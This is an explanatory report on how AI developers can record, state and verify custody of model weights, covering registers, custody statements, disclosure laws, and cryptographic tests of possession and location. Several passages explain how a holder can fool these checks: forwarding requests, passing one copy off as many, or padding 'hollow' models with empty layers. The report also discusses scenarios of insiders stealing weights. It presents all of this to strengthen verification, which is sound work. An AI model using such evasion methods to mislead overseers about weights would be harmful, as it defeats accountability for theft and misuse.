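RAND's Level 3 framework, published in August 2026, is more detailed. Its 262 controls address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible, and are adapted from a general catalogue of security controls by the US standards agency NIST. The Level 5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues builds on the same catalogue, so a developer aiming for Level 3 now and Level 5 later should be able to keep one register for both. But an outsider can't tell from a company's security level how many copies it has or where they are, so anyone who needs to know that should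 ask for the register.

The Level 5 standard, still a preliminary draft, confines readable weights to "weight enclaves", isolated networks that contain only the machines that need them. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection. The standard also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so anyone moving the weights to another site has to take them there on an encrypted drive. Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one of them must have the highest of the standard's five levels of clearance.

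These rules would make a register far easier to check. If the weights can reach another site only on a drive, every new site in the register should have a matching drive, two approvals and a delivery. But the rules might prevent a company from training one model across several sites, because the machines would need to exchange too much data. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and invite suggestions.

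### Delivering weights to Los Alamos

Developers already place weights on isolated networks that belong to other organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in August that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running a later model, o3. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine.

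This copy would be awkward to enter in a register because OpenAI supplied the model, a company called Triad National Security manages the laboratory for the US government, and the users come from three institutions. The entry needs to name one of these organisations as the legal holder and state who has the key. It should also identify the model by its hash, since the plan named o1 "or another o-series model" and the laboratory received o3.

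The laboratory's announcement does not describe how the weights arrived. Getting files onto an isolated network often means carrying a drive to it, and a delivery of that kind needs a series of signed receipts:

1. Before the drive leaves, the developer records its serial number, the number on its tamper-evident seal, the hash of the encrypted files and the names of the people who approved the transfer.
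2. The courier signs when collecting the drive and the laboratory signs when receiving it, with the time of each.
3. The laboratory checks the seal and hashes the encrypted files. If everything matches, it signs to confirm this.
4. Only then does the developer send the key, by a separate route, and a named person signs for it.
5. The laboratory decrypts the weights, checks them against the manifest, and records which machine they are on and any backups or caches it has made.
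6. Someone returns, wipes or destroys the drive and signs a record of what they did.

If the developer sends the decryption key only after the drive arrives, anyone who finds a drive lost on the way can't use the file on it. The drive still needs its own entry in the register from the moment the developer writes the weights to it, so a single delivery creates at least two entries.

The developer may have to take the last two receipts largely on trust, because its staff may not have clearance to enter the building. The drive may not come back, since secure sites often keep or destroy any storage device connected to a classified machine. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends chain-of-custody tracking and destruction for retired hardware, and a delivery drive needs the same treatment. The receipt for its destruction should include the serial number from the first receipt, so the developer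 can close the right entry.

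## Writing a custody statement and judging how far to believe it

Most people who ask about custody will receive a custody statement and never see the register, so they depend on the signer's knowledge and honesty. Precise wording reduces that dependence because other people can check a specific claim against what they know.

### What to put in the statement

The developer with 40 listed copies might tell a customer, "We store our model weights securely in Europe, and only authorised staff can access them." The customer could discover almost nothing that would prove this wrong. If a copy turned up in Singapore, the developer could reply that it was an old checkpoint and that "our model weights" meant the current version. "Authorised staff" means anyone the developer has authorised, and "securely" has no agreed meaning.

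A more useful statement has seven parts:

| Part | Wording | What a reader could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Files | "The final weights, identified by the hashes in our manifest of 3 February. We have not covered checkpoints or compressed versions." | A customer running a file with a different hash would know that the statement doesn't cover it. |
| Date | "Noon on 1 June." | A partner who already had an unlisted copy that day could show that the list was incomplete. |
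| Places | "We know of 40 copies: 14 in Switzerland, 18 in Germany, 6 in Ireland and 2 in Norway. The attached register gives the addresses." | An inspector could visit an address and find no copy there. |
| Keys | "Our security team can decrypt 37 copies. Two directors acting together can decrypt copy 36, and customers can decrypt copies 39 and 40. Six members of the security team work in Canada." | A regulator would see that people outside Europe can read the weights. |
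| Checks | "From 25 to 31 May, our staff searched 2,850 of our 3,000 storage locations for files with the listed hashes." | An engineer would know that this search misses compressed copies. |
| Exceptions | "We did not search 120 backup tapes or 30 machines at customers' sites. The customers told us that those machines hold no unlisted copies." | A cautious reader could ask the developer to search the tapes. |
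| Signatory | "Anna Keller, head of security. I supervised the search myself and relied on the cloud company for the addresses in Germany." | The reader knows whom to question, and about what. |

The precise version may well sound less reassuring because it discloses 150 unsearched locations and six key holders in Canada, but the vague version could describe the same company. A customer who prefers reassuring statements will tend to get vague ones from every company.

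A custody statement about a single moment doesn't cover what happened before it. A statement about noon on 1 June can be true even if another copy existed throughout April and someone deleted it in May. A customer who cares about April needs a statement covering a period, and the developer needs logs of copying and deletion to support it. The date a statement covers should also be close to the date it is signed. Under Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each of the company's regular risk reports describes the company as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

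A custody statement also needs to define "we", because one company's statement may not cover copies that a sister company holds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU.

The signatory should be someone who could order a search and would hear about the results. "To the best of my knowledge" is reasonable if the statement lists the checks made. Without the list, someone who had made no enquiries could truthfully write it.

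A company that reports no exceptions across 3,000 storage locations has probably not looked very hard, although readers tend to treat exceptions as bad news. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports several lapses from the first year, including a round of model evaluations that it finished three days late. Admissions this small suggest that somebody compared the policy with what the company had done, but they don't prove that the company reported everything.

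### Four ways a statement can fail

Suppose the developer's statement leaves out a copy of the weights on a server in Virginia. The signer may be lying, or she may not know about the copy because a researcher made it for an experiment and told nobody. She may have worded the statement to exclude it, by covering only the "final weights" when the server has a checkpoint from an hour before the end of training. Or the statement may have been accurate on 1 June, and a researcher made the copy on 2 June.

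A custody statement can look the same whether it is uninformed, narrowly worded, outdated or a lie, but each problem calls for a different response. Asking what the developer searched will often expose ignorance, and asking for definitions will expose narrow wording. An expiry date limits how long an outdated statement can circulate. Lying is the hardest to deal with because a liar can answer all these questions fluently. To guard against it, the reader needs evidence from someone else, such as a partner's records, and it helps if the signer would lose a lot by being caught.

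### Cambridge Analytica's deletion certificates

In real cases it can be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data from about 270,000 Facebook users and tens of millions of their friends. He trained an algorithm to predict people's personalities from the Facebook pages they liked, and supplied the scores to Cambridge Analytica, a company that profiled voters for political campaigns. The case involved training data, a model and the model's output.

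Two US government complaints make allegations about what happened next. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, filed *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*. The SEC (2019), which regulates financial markets, filed the other against Facebook.

In December 2015, after a newspaper report, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed to Facebook that he had passed on personality scores. Facebook told both of them to delete the scores and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica later replied that it had deleted the data. In June 2016, Kogan signed a certificate that he had deleted all the data from his app. In it he contradicted the earlier account by disclosing that he had also handed over names, birthdays, locations and some page likes. Cambridge Analytica gave Facebook a similar certificate in April 2017, sixteen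 months after the original request.

The FTC names Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate, SCL Elections, as the certifying company. It alleged that other people or organisations still had the data or models based on it. According to the SEC, Kogan had given data about roughly 30 million people to another business, "Company A", in autumn 2014 under a separate agreement.

The certificates may therefore have accurately described the signers' own copies but still given Facebook little protection. Ignorance probably doesn't explain what Kogan and Cambridge Analytica left out in December 2015, because Kogan had transferred the data himself and Cambridge Analytica had paid his company £200,000 under the agreement that covered it. The complaints don't establish whether the later certificates were lies.

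Facebook could have asked for a list of everyone who had received the data, along with the contracts, which might have revealed Company A. It could also have asked for a certificate covering anything the signers had trained on the data or calculated from it. A model can keep much of the data's commercial value after the data is deleted, which is one reason regulators and courts sometimes order companies to delete models too.

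Facebook also had its own evidence to weigh against the assurances. From August to November 2016, some of its advertising staff knew that Cambridge Analytica was naming advertising audiences by personality trait for certain clients. This was a good reason to ask whether Cambridge Analytica had kept the scores, though it didn't prove that it had, because the firm might have worked out those traits from other data.

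Kogan's company dissolved in October 2017, Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and SCL Elections went into liquidation in April 2019. Threatening to sue has little effect once a company no longer exists. A developer that gives its weights to a small partner may therefore want a director to sign personally and the contract to specify who takes charge of the copy if the partner fails.

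### A certificate that had lapsed

Two of the FTC's three charges against Cambridge Analytica concerned its membership of Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let US companies receive personal data from the EU if they certified that they followed certain principles. Cambridge Analytica joined on 11 May 2017 and let its certification expire a year later. Its website still claimed membership on 27 November 2018, 200 days after the certification expired.

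The company had filed for bankruptcy in the month the certification lapsed, so perhaps nobody was looking after the website. Statements can easily go out of date this way without anyone deciding to mislead. A reader could have discovered the lapse in a minute, because the US Department of Commerce published a list showing whether each company's certification was current. It is safer to check a certificate with the body that keeps the records than with the company that displays it.

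A company that left Privacy Shield but kept personal data from its time in the scheme also had to confirm every year that it was still protecting that data. The FTC alleged that Cambridge Analytica never gave this confirmation. A similar rule would suit a cloud company that still has a backup of a developer's weights after their contract ends.

No public body keeps a list of current custody statements, so each statement needs its own expiry date. The developer might make its statement valid for 90 days and promise to notify recipients before then if it adds a site, gives someone new a key or finds another copy.

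Readers should also note which version of a policy a statement relies on. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. It keeps the old versions online and marks the changes in some of them, so a reader can check what the company had promised on a given day.

### Who counts as an insider

A dispute about that policy shows how much one word can matter. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised to make models that needed its ASL-3 security standard "highly protected" against most attempts to steal their weights. (ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3 and is separate from RAND's Security Level 3.) It promised to guard against attackers including "corporate espionage teams". On 14 May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from those attackers, meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process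 the weights or can request temporary access.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to how Anthropic was applying this standard in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He argued that Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise to withstand corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them backed a theft, its staff could get unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights, and that such a group would count as a corporate espionage team. He considered such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6%.

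Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic also applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky argued that the May change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope, because "insider" could naturally include people with authorised access at other companies. He pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support this.

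Habryka answered that such a definition would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with that authority, and didn't know why the policy referred to access to "systems" instead. He thought Anthropic's promise covered partner employees who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to use the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

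Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 includes a copy of the standard in which the definition of insiders is in a footnote to the words "internal employees". In explaining the change, Anthropic also referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft".

If Anthropic's promise covers most data centre staff, whether Anthropic broke it depends on whether those staff could extract the weights. That depends on arrangements Anthropic won't describe. One commenter noted that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff can't access customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that protection. Habryka replied that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could probably still get the weights.

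Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still excludes sophisticated insiders. It defines them by their access to systems that process the weights, but does not specify whether a partner's staff can be insiders. The developer in the worked example could avoid this ambiguity by naming the groups it means: "We have assessed the risk of theft by our own employees and contractors, but not by the cloud company's staff in Frankfurt."

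### What AI companies publish about their weights

Weight security is a standard topic in company safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them and treats it as one of their common components. But a company can describe how it protects its weights at length without revealing where they are or who has them. Recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI would answer only some of a reader's questions:

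| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies host the weights? | Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the main commercial models; Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds for the government versions | No names |
| In which countries, and how many copies? | No figures or countries in its list of models | No figures or countries |
| How do staff get access? | A second employee must approve each request | More than one person must approve access |
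| Who is an insider? | Unclear for partners' staff | Employees and contractors |

OpenAI's framework is a public summary of a fuller document for European purposes, so regulators may know more than the table suggests. Publishing the addresses would help a thief, so a developer can reasonably give the full statement privately to a regulator or customer and publish only a commitment to it.

Both companies mostly describe rules and controls, which doesn't show that the rules were followed or the controls were in place. In its 2025 report, for example, Anthropic requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs and protection against insiders. A custody statement would add who checked that each partner had these controls, and when. Both companies also cite outside certifications, which are only as informative as the assurance reports behind them.

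### Reporting duties and false statements

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects model weights it hasn't made public from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law doesn't require developers to list the copies of those weights or where they are kept.

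Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The law counts stealing weights as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft that has harmed no one may therefore have nothing to report under this part of the definition. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

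SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a signer who didn't know about a copy may have a defence, and a record of the search for copies would help to support it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half a percent of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. A false promise to a customer that its copy is in Germany might not break this law, because the promise may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

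The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The state can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own compliance framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy wouldn't carry that penalty, although a false statement about catastrophic risk could still break the law.

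New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation will reach $1 million.

European rules come closer to requiring a register. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose security measures include a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores a model's parameters. OpenAI's published list of protections doesn't mention such a registry, though OpenAI says the list isn't exhaustive. Signatories to the code should send a first report of a serious cybersecurity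 breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider could therefore be fined for a narrowly worded answer even if every sentence in it was true.

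Older laws may also apply. The SEC accused Facebook of misleading investors from January 2016 to March 2018 by telling them that its users' data might be misused, when it had known since December 2015 that the data had been misused. More than 30 employees knew that user data had been transferred to Cambridge Analytica, but Facebook had no specific procedure for assessing whether such information belonged in its reports to investors. An AI company would risk a similar accusation if it told investors that its weights might be stolen when it knew they already had been.

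Someone who receives a false statement privately can't count on a regulator to act. None of the FTC's charges against Cambridge Analytica concerned the deletion certificates, even though the complaint described them. A developer that relies on a partner's custody statement should therefore have a contract that includes a right to inspect, consequences for a false statement, and a deadline for the partner to report a theft. The EU code gives the developer five days to report a breach after becoming aware of it, so a cloud company that waits ten days to tell the developer can delay the report to regulators by ten days.

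## Testing that a party holds the file it says it holds

A contractual right to inspect a partner's copy is only useful if the inspection is hard to fake. Asking the partner for a weight file's hash and comparing it with the manifest doesn't prove that the partner has the file. The partner could have copied the hash from the manifest without ever receiving the weights, or calculated it before deleting the file.

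### Asking for a new answer each time

The checker can prevent this by sending the partner a random number, called a challenge, and asking for the hash of that number followed by the whole file. Nobody could have saved the answer in advance, because nobody knew the number.

The random number has to come before the file because SHA-256 works through its input from start to finish and carries forward only a 32-byte running result. If the number came after the file, the partner could save the running result at the end of the file, delete all 2 TB, and finish the calculation for any number the checker sent.

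Even when the number comes first, the partner has to read the whole file for every test, which takes about 17 minutes. The checker also needs to know the right answer. A developer can work it out from its own copy, or prepare a list of challenges and answers before handing the file over. A list for a year of daily tests would take up only 23 KB, but it has to stay secret and each challenge can be used only once. A regulator that has never had the weights can't work out the answers or prepare a list.

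### Checking random blocks

A Merkle tree removes both problems, because the checker needs only the top hash from the signed manifest:

1. The checker picks some block numbers at random and sends them to the holder.
2. The holder returns those blocks, each with the 29 hashes that link it to the top of the tree.
3. The checker recalculates the top hash from each block. If any result is wrong, the holder fails.

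The holder can't keep the tree and delete the weights, because it has to supply the blocks themselves.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing. One random block is intact with probability 1 − *f*, so *c* random blocks are all intact with probability (1 − *f*)^*c*. The chance of catching the loss is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*

If 1% of the blocks are missing, checking 300 random blocks has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of detecting the loss, and checking 460 has a 99% chance. In the worked example, each block and its proof take 4,096 + 928 = 5,024 bytes, so 460 blocks with their proofs take 2.3 MB, about a millionth of the file. A file ten times larger would need the same number of blocks and slightly longer proofs.

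| Missing from the file | Chance that 460 blocks catch it | Blocks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | About 460 |
| 0.1% | 37% | About 4,600 |
| One block | About one in a million | Nearly all of them |

One block contains 2,048 of the trillion parameters. Losing it would probably make little difference to the model's answers, but the loss would matter to a court that has ordered someone to preserve the exact file.

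A partner with only a compressed version would fail this test, even though it can run the model. A cloud company without the key can pass a test on an encrypted file. To test for custody, the checker should use the tree for the readable weights. Each test reveals about 940,000 parameters to the checker, but even a daily test for a year would reveal only about 0.03% of the model.

### Provable data possession

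Ateniese and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, reduced the holder's answer from megabytes to a few hundred bytes. (The figures of 300 and 460 blocks also come from their paper.) Their method suits an owner who hands over a file without keeping a copy:

1. The owner uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each block, then gives the blocks and tags to a storage company.
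2. To run a test, the owner names some random blocks and gives each a random multiplier.
3. The company multiplies the blocks and adds them up, does the equivalent with the tags, and returns the two results.
4. The owner uses the key to check that the results match.

Here is a simplified version with two blocks from the toy tree, 3391 and 8027. The owner's key is 7, and each block also has its own secret number, 42 for the first and 23 for the second. A tag is 7 times the block plus its secret number:

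- 7 × 3391 + 42 = 23,779
- 7 × 8027 + 23 = 56,212

The owner sends the multipliers 3 and 5. The company returns 3 × 3391 + 5 × 8027 = 50,308 for the blocks and 3 × 23,779 + 5 × 56,212 = 352,397 for the tags. The owner calculates 7 × 50,308 + 3 × 42 + 5 × 23 = 352,397, which matches the company's total for the tags, and accepts the answer. If the company had lost the second block and guessed 8000, the owner would have got 351,452 and rejected the answer. Real schemes use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that the company can't work out the key from the tags.

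Anyone with the key can make a valid tag for any block, including an invented one. The method therefore works for a developer testing a cloud company, but not for a regulator testing a developer that made its own tags. The regulator should use the Merkle tree.

### Proofs of retrievability

Random sampling catches large losses but usually misses small ones. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs: Proofs of Retrievability for Large Files*, made the small ones harmless. In their method, the owner prepares the file before handing it over:

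1. Add error-correcting data, which are extra blocks that can be used to rebuild missing ones.
2. Encrypt everything.
3. Insert "sentinels", random blocks that look just like the encrypted ones.
4. Shuffle all the blocks, keeping a secret record of where the sentinels are.

To run a test, the owner asks for the blocks at a few sentinel positions. A company that has deleted a tenth of the file will have lost about a tenth of the sentinels, because it couldn't tell which blocks were sentinels. Each sentinel works only once, so the owner has to insert enough for all future tests. A checker with a Merkle tree of the prepared file can instead sample any blocks, any number of times.

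In the worked example, recovering from the loss of any 1% of the file takes at least 20 GB of extra data. A cheat must then delete more than 1% to make the file unrecoverable, and checking 460 random blocks has a 99% chance of catching that. The shuffling matters because practical error-correcting codes often work on small groups of blocks. Someone who knew which blocks belonged together could make a group unrecoverable by deleting just a few of them.

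Nobody can run a model from the shuffled file without first undoing these steps. The method therefore suits backups, such as copy 36 in the vault near Dublin, better than copies that serve customers.

### One file posing as forty

Passing any of these tests shows that the holder could get the blocks when the checker asked for them, but the blocks may not have been on its own disks. Another company could quickly send it 460 blocks, which total only 1.9 MB. A tight deadline makes it harder to get the blocks from elsewhere in time.

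The worked example's 40 copies also share one top hash, so a party holding a single copy could pass the test for all 40. A storage company paid to keep three copies could keep only one and save the cost of the other two.

If the developer encrypts each copy with a different key, a cloud company without the keys can't pass off copy 1 as copy 14. But the developer still could, by keeping one unencrypted copy and encrypting whichever blocks the checker requests.

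*Proof of Replication* (Benet, Dalrymple and Greco, 2017) describes proofs of replication, which replace quick encryption with a deliberately slow encoding that differs for each copy. The holder encodes the whole file, publishes the top hash of the result and proves that it did the encoding correctly. The checker then samples the encoded copy, with a deadline much shorter than the encoding time, so a holder that had deleted the encoded copy couldn't recreate it in time.

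Filecoin, a network that pays people to store files, uses this method. It divides data into sectors of 32 or 64 gibibytes, and encoding one sector typically takes hours because the computer has to compute 11 layers one after another. A 2 TB copy would fill 59 of the smaller sectors, and 40 copies would fill 2,360. Decoding is slow too, so the developer would also need ordinary copies to run the model.

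These tests would prove that at least 40 copies exist, which is useful to someone worried about losing the model. They wouldn't rule out extra copies, which would matter to someone worried about theft. They also wouldn't show that the copies are in different buildings, so a single fire could still destroy them all.

### Judging by the model's answers

A checker can also ask the party to use the weights. If the party's answers could only have come from a particular model, someone is running that model. This test needs no tree or tags, and any customer can try it.

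However, recognising a model from its text is unreliable. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that a provider's hidden instructions can change the model's wording so much that tests wrongly flag honest providers for substituting another model. Many services also discard the text when a model calls a tool, such as a search engine, so a checker may have no text to examine. *AgentProv* tests how the model uses tools instead.

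*TOPLOC* uses more direct evidence, a compact fingerprint of the numbers the model calculates internally while writing its answer. The provider sends this fingerprint, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, to a checker with its own copy of the weights. The checker repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small differences between types of chip. In the paper's experiments, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. It would suit a developer that wants to know whether a cloud partner is running the full-precision weights, but not a regulator without a copy of the weights.

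Like block sampling, both methods are vulnerable to a company that lacks the weights but forwards the questions to one that has them.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference lets someone who doesn't have a model's weights check that those weights produced a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights, applied to the customer's prompt, give that answer. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", the checker learns nothing else about the weights. Hardware attestation can provide similar evidence with less computation, but the checker has to trust the chip.

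These proofs were far too slow until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system took about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes researchers speeding them up over the past two years, and two systems from late 2026 show this progress.

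Anthropic and several academic partners announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), having tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one chip. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. The other system, from Solberg's *Sable* (2026), works with smaller models but longer texts. The figures for FlashProve come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

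| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Cost compared with just running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
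| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

(The two cost figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.)

The last row matters most for a secret model. Each Sable proof reveals a few values from every part of the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's design.

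Both systems' proofs also apply to an integer version of the model, because the ordinary arithmetic that AI chips use can give slightly different results from one run to the next. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's only 86% of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this conversion. Its proofs cover ordinary number formats and random sampling, and a computer can check an 8-megabyte proof in about 10 milliseconds.

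Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to every number the model calculated. The checker then picks one number in the output and works back to the input, choosing a random earlier number at each layer and checking that the true weights lead to the next one. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method can expose a model that behaves very differently from the right one, but it does not show that every step was correct, and it reveals some of the weights.

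A proof of inference usually gives less evidence that someone has a file, for the effort involved, than checking 460 random blocks. A short prompt may also leave much of the file untested. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. A proof of inference is worth the effort when the checker must not see any weights, or wants to know whether the stored file is the model that customers are using. It can't rule out forwarding, since a company without the weights could pass on another company's proof along with the answer.

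### Hollow models

A proof of inference doesn't show that the committed weights are valuable. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can hide a small model inside a much larger one and still produce valid proofs for the larger one.

The first method adds layers that do nothing. In the usual design of language models, each layer calculates a change and adds it to its input. If the weights in a layer are all zero, the change is zero, and an input of (3, −1) comes out as (3, −1). A provider can add any number of these layers without affecting the answers. It runs only the small model for customers and includes the empty layers when someone asks for a proof.

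The second method makes the model wider by repeating its internal numbers. Models regularly rescale these numbers by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. For (3, −1), the average is 1 and the spread is 2, so the result is (1, −1). Repeating the numbers to get (3, −1, 3, −1) doesn't change the average or the spread, so the result is (1, −1, 1, −1). The copies stay identical from layer to layer, and the provider combines them at the end to get the small model's answer.

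Block sampling has the same weakness. Suppose the invented developer's model really had 100 billion parameters, or 200 GB, and the developer added 900 billion zeros before publishing the top hash. The developer wouldn't need to store the zeros, because it could produce a block of them whenever a checker asked. It could then pass every test for a 2 TB file while storing only 200 GB. The sampling formula only works if the holder can't recreate a missing block.

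Gong and colleagues' attack requires the provider to choose the weights in secret, so it fails if the checker already has a trustworthy hash of the real model, as it would for published weights. For a secret model, an independent inspector could examine the readable weights when the developer commits to them. Long runs of zeros are easy to spot, but a careful cheat could fill most of an empty layer with random-looking numbers and set only its final step to zero. The inspector should also remove layers one at a time and see whether the answers change, which would expose the first method but not the second.

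A hollow model matters most if a price or a legal threshold depends on the number of parameters. Someone who only wants to know whether the developer still has a working model may not mind, because the small model inside gives the same answers.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that see significant internal use. The announcement did not include hashes of the weights or a way for outsiders to check that Anthropic still has them.

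Anthropic has little to gain from secretly deleting a few terabytes, so the main risk is probably accidental loss, and proofs of replication would be excessive. Anthropic could store two or three backups at different sites, with error-correcting data, and let an independent checker sample 460 blocks from each every few months. The checker should choose the blocks, because otherwise Anthropic could unknowingly keep testing the undamaged part of a damaged file.

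The checker also needs to know that the file is the model Anthropic released. This is easiest to check while customers are still using the model. An auditor could watch Anthropic hash the weights on a machine that serves customers, and Anthropic could publish the hash. A proof of inference might eventually replace the auditor's visit, but FlashProve would require Anthropic to disclose the model's design. If Anthropic publishes a hash only after retiring the model, the hash identifies whichever file the company chose, which might not be the released model. The checker could still compare the file's outputs with answers that customers saved, but this is weaker evidence.

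A backup can pass every block test and still be useless if Anthropic has lost the key, the tokenizer or the software that runs the model. So about once a year, someone should decrypt a backup, load the model and run a few prompts through it.

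## Testing where a file is held

A cloud company that passes the block test has the weights within reach, but they could be on another continent. Suppose a customer wants to confirm that copy 14 in the worked example really is in Frankfurt. It could use six kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What the customer relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | The signer's knowledge and honesty | The customer has nothing to check |
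| Cloud region settings and logs | Records that the developer passes on | They show where the developer asked for the file to be, and the developer chooses which to pass on |
| The cloud company's confirmation | The cloud company's records and honesty | The company may be careless, or may gain by moving the file |
| Network timing | The speed of light | It gives an area, not an address |
| A location check on a chip | Timing, plus a secret key in the chip | It locates the chip, not the file |
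| A visit | The inspector's own equipment | It covers one building on one day |

The cloud company can name the building that holds a file, while response times may narrow the location only to a few hundred kilometres. But the company's confirmation is still a promise. Peterson, Gondree and Beverly warned in *A Position Paper on Data Sovereignty* (2011) that a careless or dishonest provider might move data overseas to save money, whatever its contract said. The two kinds of evidence work well together, because response times can show that the file is at least in the same area as the promised address.

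*Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes the popular method of looking up a server's internet address as unsuitable for verifying location because the location is easy to fake. The paper also notes that a certificate based on a single check gives no assurance about where the server is later.

### What a round trip proves

To test a machine's location, the checker uses a landmark, a server in a known place. The landmark sends the machine a random number, and the machine sends back a reply that depends on it. The number has to be unpredictable, or the machine could reply before the number arrived and seem closer than it is.

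No signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the signal can have covered at most *ct* in both directions together, so the machine is within *ct*/2 of the landmark. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms):

- in a vacuum, 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
- in optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

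The fibre figure is more useful, but it holds only if the signal went by fibre all the way. Someone with a radio or laser link could beat it, but nobody can beat the vacuum figure.

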